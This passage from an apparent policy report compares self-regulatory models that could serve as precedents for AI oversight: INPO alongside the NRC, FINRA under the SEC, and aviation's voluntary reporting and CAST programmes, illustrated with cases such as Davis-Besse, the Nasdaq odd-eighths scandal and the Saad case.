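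If a member still will not act, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the member's chief executive and then its board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO reported in 2007 that it had never needed to do this, and that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. The absence of suspensions could mean that the threat works very well or that INPO is reluctant to use it.

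INPO now collects data from every plant continuously and visits each one about every two years, alternating between its own site visits and reviews for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after the Chernobyl accident. The weakest plants get the most attention. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said that just under 70 per cent of stations were in the category that needs the least attention (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). INPO wants to raise that share to 90 per cent by 2030, and it also decides whether plants have reached the target.

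INPO spends about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, and employs about 375 people, including those on loan from utilities. A council of outsiders advises the board but has no vote on it. INPO would seem to do badly on three of the five questions about self-regulatory bodies: who writes the rules, who pays and what the public can see.

### What the NRC adds

The NRC licenses plants, makes binding rules, fines companies that break them, and can shut plants down. INPO can only pressure a utility, by threatening its insurance or embarrassing its chief executive, and cannot shut down a reactor during a dispute.

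The NRC also has two resident inspectors at each operating plant, who see it on ordinary days as well as when it has prepared for visitors. Procedures the agency adopted in 1990 require them to read INPO's evaluation reports and check whether the findings broadly match their own. They may not keep the reports or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

This separation is deliberate, because plant staff would have less reason to speak frankly to INPO if every admission could become evidence for a fine. But if INPO discovers that a plant has broken a federal rule, it first tells the managers so that they can report it, and it must make sure the NRC learns of it if they do not.

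The NRC and INPO are most closely linked in training. NRC rules require plants to train their staff properly, but the agency leaves the decision on whether each programme is good enough to the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which INPO convenes. Five people hear each case, at most two of them from nuclear utilities, and the NRC nominates some of the candidates for the board. The NRC also checks the process every year. Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only INPO activity tied directly to NRC regulation.

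### Peach Bottom: INPO warned and the NRC acted

According to Rees, INPO repeatedly criticised the management of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the improvements the company promised achieved little. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. Investigators found that some had also played video games there.

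INPO's assessment of Peach Bottom was right, but it had little effect for years because the company lost no revenue when it fell short of INPO's expectations. Once the NRC shut down the reactors, the company was losing money on replacement power, and its directors had strong reason to ask what had gone wrong.

INPO became more effective after the shutdown. It criticised the company's first recovery plans, and in early 1988 its president, Zack Pate, harshly condemned the company's senior management. The company's chief executive and president both left soon afterwards. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, and the first reactor did not restart until 1989.

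The episode supports INPO's defenders in one respect, because INPO had seen the plant's weak management long before the more obvious problem of operators sleeping in the control room came to light. But a private body that sees a danger early and cannot stop the plant needs someone else who can. INPO's warnings were also confidential, so people living near Peach Bottom could not have used them to demand action sooner.

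### Davis-Besse: both missed the corrosion

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the earlier valve failure, came much closer to a serious accident in 2002. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, some of which had leaked through cracks in the lid of the steel reactor vessel and eaten away the metal for years. That March, workers found a football-sized cavity where the acid had gone through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the high-pressure water.

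Earlier warning signs included rust-coloured deposits on the lid, photographed during a refuelling stop in 2000, and filters inside the reactor building that kept clogging. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had not cleaned and inspected the lid properly, and it gave the NRC misleading information about the lid's condition.

The NRC could also have found the damage. In 2001 it asked plants of this type to look for cracks in their reactor lids, and its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. But the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that the decision was strongly influenced by how much the agency wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost.

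INPO's peer reviewers also missed the corrosion when they evaluated the plant during these years. The industry already knew of the danger. INPO acknowledged in 2007 that there had been notable leaks of borated water since the early 1980s, some of which had corroded reactor components. INPO had been sending specialists to look for damage in steam generators since 1996 but started similar visits for boric acid corrosion only in 2003.

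INPO now calls Davis-Besse a defining moment for the industry. It wrote a case study for managers to discuss at every American plant and checked that each plant had followed its recommendations. Spreading lessons from one plant to the others is one of the things INPO does best, and the industry had failed to do it after a valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977.

A second inspector makes a plant safer only if it is likely to make different mistakes from the first. At Davis-Besse, the NRC and INPO both relied heavily on what the company told them, and good results elsewhere in the plant gave them little reason for suspicion. The NRC still uses operating data that INPO collects, which spares plants from reporting everything twice, but an error in the data could mislead both organisations.

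The NRC may also inspect less because INPO inspects so much. In 1981, the NRC sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. From 1982, it reduced this to between three and six plants a year because INPO had begun similar, more thorough evaluations. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the earlier cut shows that this could happen.

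A vote on 25 March, together with other changes, reduces routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency cites the plants' better performance, new technology and directions from Congress and the president. It notes that resident inspectors will stay at every plant. But according to Camacho, Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. INPO is a large part of that culture, so the public would depend more on a body whose findings it cannot read.

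### Better numbers, and several possible causes

American plants run far better than they did when INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant had a capacity factor of 63 per cent, which is the share it produced of the electricity it could have made in a year at constant full power. The median was above 91 per cent by 2007. INPO reported more than 93 per cent for the end of 2024, though on a slightly different measure that excludes losses beyond the managers' control.

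Sudden shutdowns, which the industry calls scrams, have also become less common. A typical plant had six automatic scrams a year in the early 1980s, but by 2007 most plants had none. Scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO and its members took steps to reduce them again.

INPO deserves some of the credit. Camacho reports that in 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled its effects on the nuclear fleet and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. A plausible reason is that INPO warns plants about failures elsewhere. If a valve fails at one plant, the others can replace theirs before it fails.

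However, every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, including better training and control rooms. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, a report from the industry's lobby group, credits the NRC, INPO and a regulatory approach that concentrates on the greatest risks. The lobby would have reason to credit self-regulation alone if the evidence supported that.

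Owners also had a financial incentive to keep plants running. A plant earns nothing while it is shut, and Place puts the cost of recovering from a simple scram at roughly $10 million. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, which let owners keep more of the profit from running plants well. Larger companies also bought plants and managed them as fleets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these two changes were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance. Some poor performers also closed permanently, which raised the average among the plants still operating.

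These figures measure reliability better than they measure safety. The two are related, because a badly maintained plant tends to break down often. But a reactor whose lid is slowly corroding can produce electricity at full power until the lid gives way.

### The price of confidentiality

INPO says its evaluations work because they are private. Its officials told GAO that plant staff would be less open if outsiders could read the reports, and that a utility would start defending its reputation and might do only what the rules required. They also thought it counterproductive to publish a plant's shortcomings when evaluators judge it against a standard of excellence. A newspaper could easily present suggested improvements to a good plant as dangers.

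The argument for keeping peer inspections confidential has some merit. A maintenance supervisor may tell a visiting peer that his crew has been skipping a check because the form is confusing. He is less likely to do so if a local newspaper will report the remark and name his plant.

But secrecy can also keep safety warnings from the public. The NRC publishes notices when it discovers a problem that could affect several plants. GAO found that on about 12 occasions over two years, the NRC decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the utilities. In February 1990, for instance, NRC staff were preparing a notice about incorrectly set relief valves, which could disable a safety system. They dropped it after INPO sent the utilities its own report, so the warning did not reach the public. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices whether or not INPO had already reported the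 problem.

INPO voluntarily gave the NRC its reports on incidents at nuclear plants, on condition that the agency not release them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information, and went to court to obtain them.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It held that information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so they stayed private. Critical Mass had argued that the NRC could order the utilities to hand the reports over. The majority answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information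 public as possible.

The ruling protected the flow of information to the NRC, since INPO might otherwise have stopped sharing its reports. But it also made information easier for a company to keep secret if the company volunteered it than if an agency ordered it, so both the company and a friendly agency might prefer to keep reporting voluntary. The four dissenters, led by the future Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wanted to keep the stricter test that courts had used until then.

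That case concerned incident reports. Plant evaluations are even harder to obtain, because NRC inspectors read them without taking copies and the Act covers only records that an agency has. A few early ones did enter the agency's files. The NRC (2020) lists INPO's evaluations of the Browns Ferry and Hatch plants, from 1982 and 1983 respectively, among documents it has released.

Confidentiality is easier to accept in nuclear power because so much else is public. Plants must report significant events to the NRC, which publishes the reports, so a reader can learn that a pump failed even if INPO's analysis is secret. Without a public regulator, the same secrecy would leave outsiders with almost no information. A compromise may be possible, such as publishing ratings several years late. INPO claims that any wider release would damage candour, but it has had little occasion to test this.

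### New companies that may not join

All the utilities that founded INPO already owned reactors or were building them, and they expected to be in the business for decades. Dozens of new companies, many with money from Silicon Valley, now hope to build small reactors. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several were reluctant to join INPO.

The Department of Energy had chosen nine companies for a programme to get new reactors running quickly, with a target of 4 July 2026. Only one of them, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join it within the year. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Two other companies said they might join, and four did not say whether they would.

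Some of this reluctance is reasonable. INPO designed its methods for large conventional plants with hundreds of employees, and a company still designing its reactor has no control room for peers to visit. Start-ups also want to protect their designs from competitors, so INPO has been signing non-disclosure agreements with some of them so it can at least talk to them. Place said INPO was in contact with most of the leading newcomers, but that the few it had not spoken to included some of the companies in the government programme.

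At least one newcomer has gone further and become a member. TerraPower, which is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, joined in July 2026, and Nuclear News described it as the first advanced reactor company to do so. TerraPower is more like the old utilities than most start-ups are, since it already has an NRC construction permit and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028.

For over forty years, every American company with a licence to run a commercial nuclear plant belonged to INPO. That record may overstate the strength of voluntary membership, because the utilities were similar companies with similar reactors, and they remembered Three Mile Island. A start-up that needs to show its investors a working reactor next year may see INPO as another source of delay. The older companies cannot make it join, even though an accident at its reactor would hurt them too.

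Other pressures may bring some of the newcomers into INPO. Insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Companies that seek an NRC licence by the usual routes must meet the NRC's training rule, which brings them into contact with INPO's accreditation system.

These pressures are weakest on the companies furthest from the traditional industry. Reactors in the pilot programme can run under the Energy Department's authority instead of an NRC licence, and INPO has not settled what its role there would be. The shared payments under the Price-Anderson Act apply only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so the owner of a single very small reactor would not have to contribute after an accident at someone else's plant.

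## Securities brokers: a private regulator under the SEC

FINRA can put a brokerage firm out of business because federal law requires brokers to join it. INPO, which is also a private body that depends on its members for money, cannot close a reactor.

### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the Wall Street crash, to supervise stock exchanges that already disciplined their own members. But thousands of dealers traded shares outside the exchanges, and the SEC had too few people to inspect them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, thought the government should hold its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun "behind the door", and preferably never use it.

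The dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which registered with the SEC in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but the Act let the NASD bar members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. An outsider then had to buy shares at the public price and could earn little by reselling them, so most firms joined.

Some firms still did not join, and from the mid-1960s the SEC inspected them itself. Congress ended this in 1983. Since then, a firm that trades securities for customers has had to join a registered association, unless it trades only on an exchange to which it belongs. FINRA is the only association open to ordinary brokers. A firm may resign from FINRA, but it must then stop selling shares to the public.

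Unlike a member of a voluntary club, a FINRA member therefore cannot escape a fine by leaving. If FINRA bars an individual broker, no member firm may employ him, although he may be able to sell insurance, which FINRA does not regulate.

FINRA took its present form in July 2007, when the NASD absorbed the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. Many large firms had belonged to both and had to follow two rulebooks. The NASD's members had to approve the merger, and the NASD offered each of them $35,000 from the expected savings. Some small firms objected because the new by-laws gave them a fixed number of board seats, whereas they had previously been able to outvote the large firms in board elections.

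### One rule, from draft to approval

Suppose an 80-year-old customer asks his brokerage firm to wire his savings to a friend he met last month. The firm may be helping a thief if it sends the money, but refusing may break its duty to follow his instructions. In October 2015 FINRA sought comment on a draft rule that would let firms delay such payments.

FINRA revised the draft and filed it with the SEC a year later. The SEC published the text on 7 November 2016, took comments of its own and approved an amended version on 3 February 2017, 88 days after publication. The law allows 90 days with an extension. Rule 2165 took effect in February 2018. It lets a firm hold back a payment for 15 business days if it reasonably suspects exploitation, and for 10 more if its own review supports the suspicion.

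The process took 28 months. The SEC had the rule for less than four of them, and FINRA's own consultation and the time it gave firms to prepare took up the rest. A private body that consults its members properly can therefore be slow even without government delay, although defenders of self-regulation often praise its speed.

### One disciplinary case, from expense claim to court

In 2025, FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations of firms, selected by risk, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It also worked on more than 6,500 "for cause" examinations or investigations, which follow a specific concern such as a complaint or a broker's dismissal.

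John Saad's case was of this second type. In 2006 Saad, a regional director at a brokerage in Atlanta, claimed expenses for a business trip to Memphis that he had not taken. His employer dismissed him and notified the NASD, as firms must when a registered person leaves. An investigation led to a formal complaint in 2007.

A hearing panel barred Saad from the industry in 2008. These panels normally have a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. Saad appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body, which has members from inside and outside the industry. The council upheld the bar in 2009, and so did the SEC in 2010.

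Saad then went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2013 the judges told the SEC to consider facts in his favour that it had ignored, including that his employer had already dismissed him. The SEC upheld the bar again. In 2017 the court asked it to consider whether a lifetime bar was a punishment rather than a protection for investors. The SEC upheld the bar for a third time, and in 2020 the court upheld that decision.

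The dispute over the trip to Memphis dragged on for fourteen years, but the SEC and the judges made FINRA justify its decision with reasons that outsiders could examine. Outsiders can't demand such reasons for an INPO rating. Most brokers settle before reaching an appeal. They usually sign a letter that accepts the penalty and gives up the hearing and the appeals, so the SEC has nothing to decide.

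### Who governs FINRA, and who pays

FINRA's board has traditionally had 22 seats, with 11 for the public, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. The board fills the public seats, and the government appoints no one.

Members pay regulatory fees based on their revenue, trading and number of brokers. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1.224 billion, about eleven times what INPO spends, and operating revenue of $1.623 billion. About two-thirds of the revenue comes from these fees, and most of the rest comes from charges for services such as registering brokers and running their qualification exams.

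In November 2024 FINRA filed a plan to raise fees, which would bring in an estimated $450 million more a year by 2029, according to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026). Trading then boomed, and FINRA returned $50 million to its members in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026.

Meanwhile, FINRA's staff fell from about 4,200 at the end of 2024 to about 3,700 a year later, largely through voluntary buyouts. FINRA presents the cuts as a gain in efficiency, and as a non-profit it has no reason to accumulate its members' money. But it could afford more examiners and chose to pay rebates instead, which its members will like.

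FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget so that its staff have no reason to punish firms to fund their own salaries. The board must approve each use of the money, and permitted uses include investor education and new technology.

### What FINRA does to offenders

In 2025 FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered individuals. It expelled one firm and suspended four, and barred 187 people and suspended another 235. Its accounts show $77.6 million in fines, although FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives $74.2 million. It ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC and other authorities.

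FINRA rarely expels firms. Its *Key Statistics* shows between one and seven expulsions a year from 2020 to 2024. It bars individuals more often, but the number of bars fell from 246 in 2020 to 182 in 2024.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions by FINRA in 2025, 22 per cent fewer than in 2024. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) describes a steady fall in such actions over the past decade. Total fines rose, but without a $26 million penalty against the trading company Robinhood they would have fallen by 15 per cent, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

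The fall in cases is hard to interpret. Brokers may be behaving better, FINRA may be going easier on them, or it may be resolving more problems informally. In 2025 it expanded a programme that lets firms correct possible faults before a formal review.

The burden may also be uneven. *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that executives at small firms have complained for years that FINRA pursues them because they cannot afford to fight back. These executives have an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable about any private regulator whose largest members have the best lawyers and pay the highest fees.

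### The missing eighths

The NASD's worst scandal came from running a market as well as regulating it. In 1971 it opened Nasdaq, an electronic system on which dealers called market makers posted the price they would pay for a share and the higher price at which they would sell it. Their margin was the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz compared 100 of the most active Nasdaq shares in 1991 with 100 similar shares on the New York and American exchanges. On the exchanges, dealers quoted prices in every eighth of a dollar. But for 70 of the 100 Nasdaq shares, including Apple, market makers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

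If no dealer quotes odd eighths, the spread can never be narrower than two eighths of a dollar, or 25 cents. Suppose the best prices available let investors sell at $20 and buy at $20¼. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250. If a single dealer offered to sell at $20⅛, the loss would be $125.

In a competitive market, some dealer should have offered that price to win the business. Christie and Schultz could not explain the missing quotes by the shares' prices or trading volumes, and they suggested that the dealers might be colluding tacitly. Other economists replied that traders in many markets prefer round numbers. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994, and on 27 May dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco abruptly began to use odd eighths, which made that explanation hard to believe. Christie, Schultz and their colleague Jeffrey Harris found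 that spreads in these shares fell by almost half, presumably too suddenly for lower dealer costs to be the reason.

The Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 firms in July 1996. Investigators had recordings of traders telling others off for breaking the convention. The SEC's own report on the NASD, published that August, concluded that the NASD had evidence of the convention by 1990 and had not investigated properly. Yet the NASD had zealously enforced its rules against firms whose customers traded rapidly through Nasdaq's small-order system, at the market makers' expense. The report also found that market makers had too much influence over the NASD's rules, its discipline and the admission of new members.

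The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on supervising the market. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

A committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had already advised the NASD to separate its regulatory arm from its market. In 1996 the NASD put them into different subsidiaries and gave the public more seats on its boards. It sold its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006, and the proceeds became the basis of FINRA's reserves, which stood at $2.3 billion at the end of 2025.

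The SEC had ample power over the NASD throughout and could have censured it in 1991 as easily as it did in 1996. But the SEC did not know what was happening, or had not looked hard enough. Two professors found out because researchers could obtain the dealers' quotes.

### Madoff and Stanford

In December 2008 the FBI arrested Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq who had also served on the NASD's board. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. For years he had bought no shares for them and had paid their withdrawals from other clients' deposits.

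Most of the blame for missing Madoff's fraud belongs to the SEC. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that it had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. None properly checked his supposed trades with an independent source. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central records of who owns American shares. A check there would have shown that his clients' shares were missing, but the investigators did not make one.

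FINRA regularly examined Madoff's brokerage without finding the fraud. It had a valid excuse, because the fraud was in his investment advisory business. The SEC or the states regulate advisers, and Congress has never given FINRA authority over them. But the adviser and the brokerage were one company, and the brokerage claimed to hold the clients' shares. A 2009 review for FINRA, led by former GAO head Charles Bowsher, found that FINRA's examiners had come across facts that warranted further questions.

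FINRA has less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford. His Houston brokerage, a FINRA member, sold certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua. They paid suspiciously high interest, and investors put in about $7 billion. Bowsher's review found that FINRA and its predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff doubted that the certificates were securities and did not pursue the matter far enough, even though they had clear authority over the brokers selling the certificates.

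SEC examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford of fraud in 1997, and they came to the same view in three later examinations. The agency's enforcement staff did not investigate seriously until 2005, and the SEC did not sue until 2009. Its inspector general found that enforcement staff had favoured cases they could finish quickly.

The SEC was in no position to correct FINRA over Stanford, since its own enforcement staff had neglected better evidence for longer.

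After these failures, FINRA set up an office to detect fraud. In 2011 SEC staff suggested that Congress could create a self-regulatory organisation for advisers or extend FINRA's authority to cover them. Congress did neither, so a firm like Madoff's would still be partly outside FINRA's authority.

### The constitutional limit on private regulators

The US Constitution gives the power to make and enforce federal law to elected officials and the people who answer to them. Courts therefore let a private body use government power only if it is subordinate to a public agency, a principle called the private non-delegation doctrine. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to calculate telephone companies' contributions to a federal fund because the Federal Communications Commission could revise the figures before they took effect.

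FINRA also rules on misconduct and can expel firms. Alpine Securities, a small firm in Utah, challenged FINRA after a FINRA hearing panel ordered the firm's expulsion in 2022 for taking customers' money through improper fees. Alpine stayed in business while it appealed within FINRA. FINRA then accused it of violating an order to stop the misconduct and began an expedited proceeding, in which an expulsion would take effect before the SEC could review it.

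The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An expelled firm would probably have closed by the time it won an appeal. But the court let FINRA's proceeding against Alpine continue and did not decide whether FINRA's structure is constitutional (Morgan Lewis, *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality*, 2024). The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left the constitutional question open.

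The question may be settled first in horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Congress copied much of the law from the Maloney Act but left out an important power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not reject a rule it thought unwise if the rule was consistent with the law. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's policy.

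The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in 2022. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the Authority's rules, as the SEC can change FINRA's. The appeals courts that have considered the amended law agree that it fixes the rule-making problem but disagree about enforcement.

The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025) upheld the law because the FTC has the final say. The FTC can review every penalty afresh, and the court had earlier reasoned that the agency could also write rules controlling how the Authority investigates. The Authority can also sue offenders in federal court, but as of December 2025 it had never done so.

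The Fifth Circuit came to the opposite conclusion in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* on 11 June 2026. Judge Kyle Duncan compared the Authority to a club of car enthusiasts who stop and ticket speeding drivers. He argued that the club would be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed each fine afterwards. He gave the example of a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. The FTC became involved only on appeal.

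Duncan's argument is strong on investigations, because a later review cannot undo a search. The Sixth Circuit reasonably answers that the FTC could require the Authority to get its approval in advance. Duncan replied that the FTC would then be rewriting a law that gives those decisions to the Authority.

The Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the Authority because the SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement and dismiss FINRA's governors. The court expressly declined to say whether FINRA is constitutional. FINRA still faces some risk from the same objection, since it too investigates, charges and fines people without asking the SEC first. Most of the older rulings in FINRA's favour concerned its rule-making and did not consider this objection.

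The horseracing law remains in force during the dispute, although an injunction blocks its enforcement in Louisiana, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. The Eighth Circuit, which had upheld the law in 2024, still had to reconsider its decision after the 2025 Supreme Court ruling. By May 2026, the losing side in the Sixth Circuit had petitioned the Supreme Court, and the *HISA Petition Appendix* (2026) includes the Sixth Circuit's opinion. In July, FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) predicted that the dispute would return to the Supreme Court. If the justices side with the Fifth Circuit, Congress may have to put an agency in charge of each stage of a private regulator's enforcement.

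### What a body without a statute would lack

Companies can copy FINRA's board, fees and hearing panels without asking anyone. They would need legislation for most of the rest:

- **Compulsory membership.** A company that rejects a voluntary body's rules can carry on selling.
- **Penalties that hurt.** A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines. Firms that want to stay in business pay anyway, because FINRA can suspend or expel them if they do not.
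- **Access to records.** FINRA can demand documents and testimony from members and their staff, and can bar anyone who refuses. A voluntary body has only the access that its members have agreed to give.
- **An outside appeal.** Saad could take his case to the SEC and then to a court. Members of a voluntary body might get independent arbitration if they wrote it into their agreement, but the public would have no agency to check the result.
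- **An overseer with powers of its own.** A body without a statute could invite an agency to watch, but the invitation would not give the agency the SEC's powers over FINRA.
- **Protection from lawsuits.** Courts generally do not let members sue FINRA for damages over its regulatory decisions, and the SEC's supervision shields many of its rules from antitrust law. Competitors who agree on standards by themselves take a greater legal risk.

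Contracts could fill some of these gaps. Members could agree to open their files and pay fines, and a court might enforce the agreement. But members may be free to leave when the rules begin to cost them money.

A purely voluntary body avoids the constitutional problem because it uses no government power and so needs no agency above it. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning implies that if Congress later made the body's tests compulsory, an agency would need the power to overrule the body on its rules, and perhaps on every investigation too.

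## Aviation: voluntary safety reporting and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not a private body, writes the rules for American aviation. It licenses pilots, airlines and aircraft designs, and it can ground any of them. Amodei wanted a similar agency for AI. Because the FAA cannot watch every flight or check every drawing, it asks pilots and airlines to report their own mistakes and lets manufacturers' employees certify much of their employers' work. The reporting has worked well, but delegated certification has a mixed record and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

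### What happens to a pilot's report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

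The FAA started a reporting programme the following April. Pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so in August 1975 NASA, which has no power over pilots, agreed to receive the reports instead. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Suppose a controller clears a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet, but the pilot sets her instruments to 11,000. She notices the mistake at 10,600 and descends. No other aircraft is near, but she has broken a rule. That evening she sends NASA a form explaining that two instructions came close together and she mixed them up.

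The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles safety reports. The form has a strip with the sender's name and contact details, which NASA's staff can use if they have questions. According to NASA, these staff are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots. They stamp the strip with the date and return it to the sender without keeping a copy. They also delete anything in the report that could identify the sender or anyone else. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA after removing the names.

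The FAA may still learn of her mistake from the controller. It can then investigate, but it cannot ask NASA for her report or use it against her. If it concludes that she broke a rule, it can put that on record, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence provided that:

- her mistake was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the competence to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
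- she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the mistake, or of when she should have noticed it.

The stamped strip is a pilot's proof that she filed a report. A pilot who flew drunk cannot protect himself by confessing, because NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, names included. It also passes on reports of accidents in full.

The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. That matters because one leak could stop thousands of pilots from reporting. However, voluntary reports are a poor guide to how common a mistake is. If twice as many pilots report climbing too high, they may be making that mistake more often, or more of them may have heard about the reporting form.

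### Reports inside an airline

Once NASA has removed the names, nobody can retrain the pilot or ask her airline about its procedures. Airlines therefore also run Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), under agreements with the FAA and usually a union. A committee made up of an airline manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reviews each report, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020).

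The three try to reach a decision that each can accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report. Once the report is accepted, the FAA takes no action against the pilot, and the airline may not use her report to discipline her. She may have to do extra training. If she refuses, the committee drops her report from the programme and the inspector refers the event to the FAA for investigation.

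The committee must exclude reckless or deliberate violations, with a narrow exception for emergencies in flight. It also excludes what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The FAA can use an entire "Big Five" report as evidence. When the committee excludes a report for another reason, the inspector may pass on basic facts such as the date and flight number, but the FAA has to gather its own evidence.

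The regulator takes part in an ASAP while the airline is still working out what went wrong, whereas INPO shows its findings to NRC inspectors only after writing them up. But the ASAP committee has little power over the airline. If ten pilots complain about the same confusing checklist, the airline may decline to rewrite it as long as it records its reason. The public is unlikely to find out, because federal law protects much of this information from disclosure.

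Any party can also leave at any time. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 when the company and the union could not agree on its terms, and restoring it took months.

Companies can report their own violations too, and the FAA will usually forgo a fine if they fix the problem promptly. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* notes that a company gets no protection if the FAA already knows of the violation. Southwest Airlines abused this policy in 2007, when it told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on dozens of Boeing 737s and then kept flying them. An FAA supervisor allowed this, and two of his inspectors later took the matter to Congress. Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million.

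### How the industry agrees on safety measures

Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, killing 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue this goal.

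Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part in CAST, described its methods in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST began with crashes like TWA's, in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. A team wrote out the sequence of events in ten well-documented accidents and looked for points at which someone could have prevented each one. The team identified 106 possible measures and estimated how effective each would be.

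Another team assessed which of these measures were practical, considering cost, technology, time, public acceptance and whether they could be carried out without a lengthy regulatory process. This left eight projects, each with a plan that named who would do what and by when.

CAST could not compel anyone to carry out these plans, but each member organisation sent senior people with authority to commit the organisation, and the other members expected it to honour its commitments. By October 2007, CAST had developed 65 projects and completed 40.

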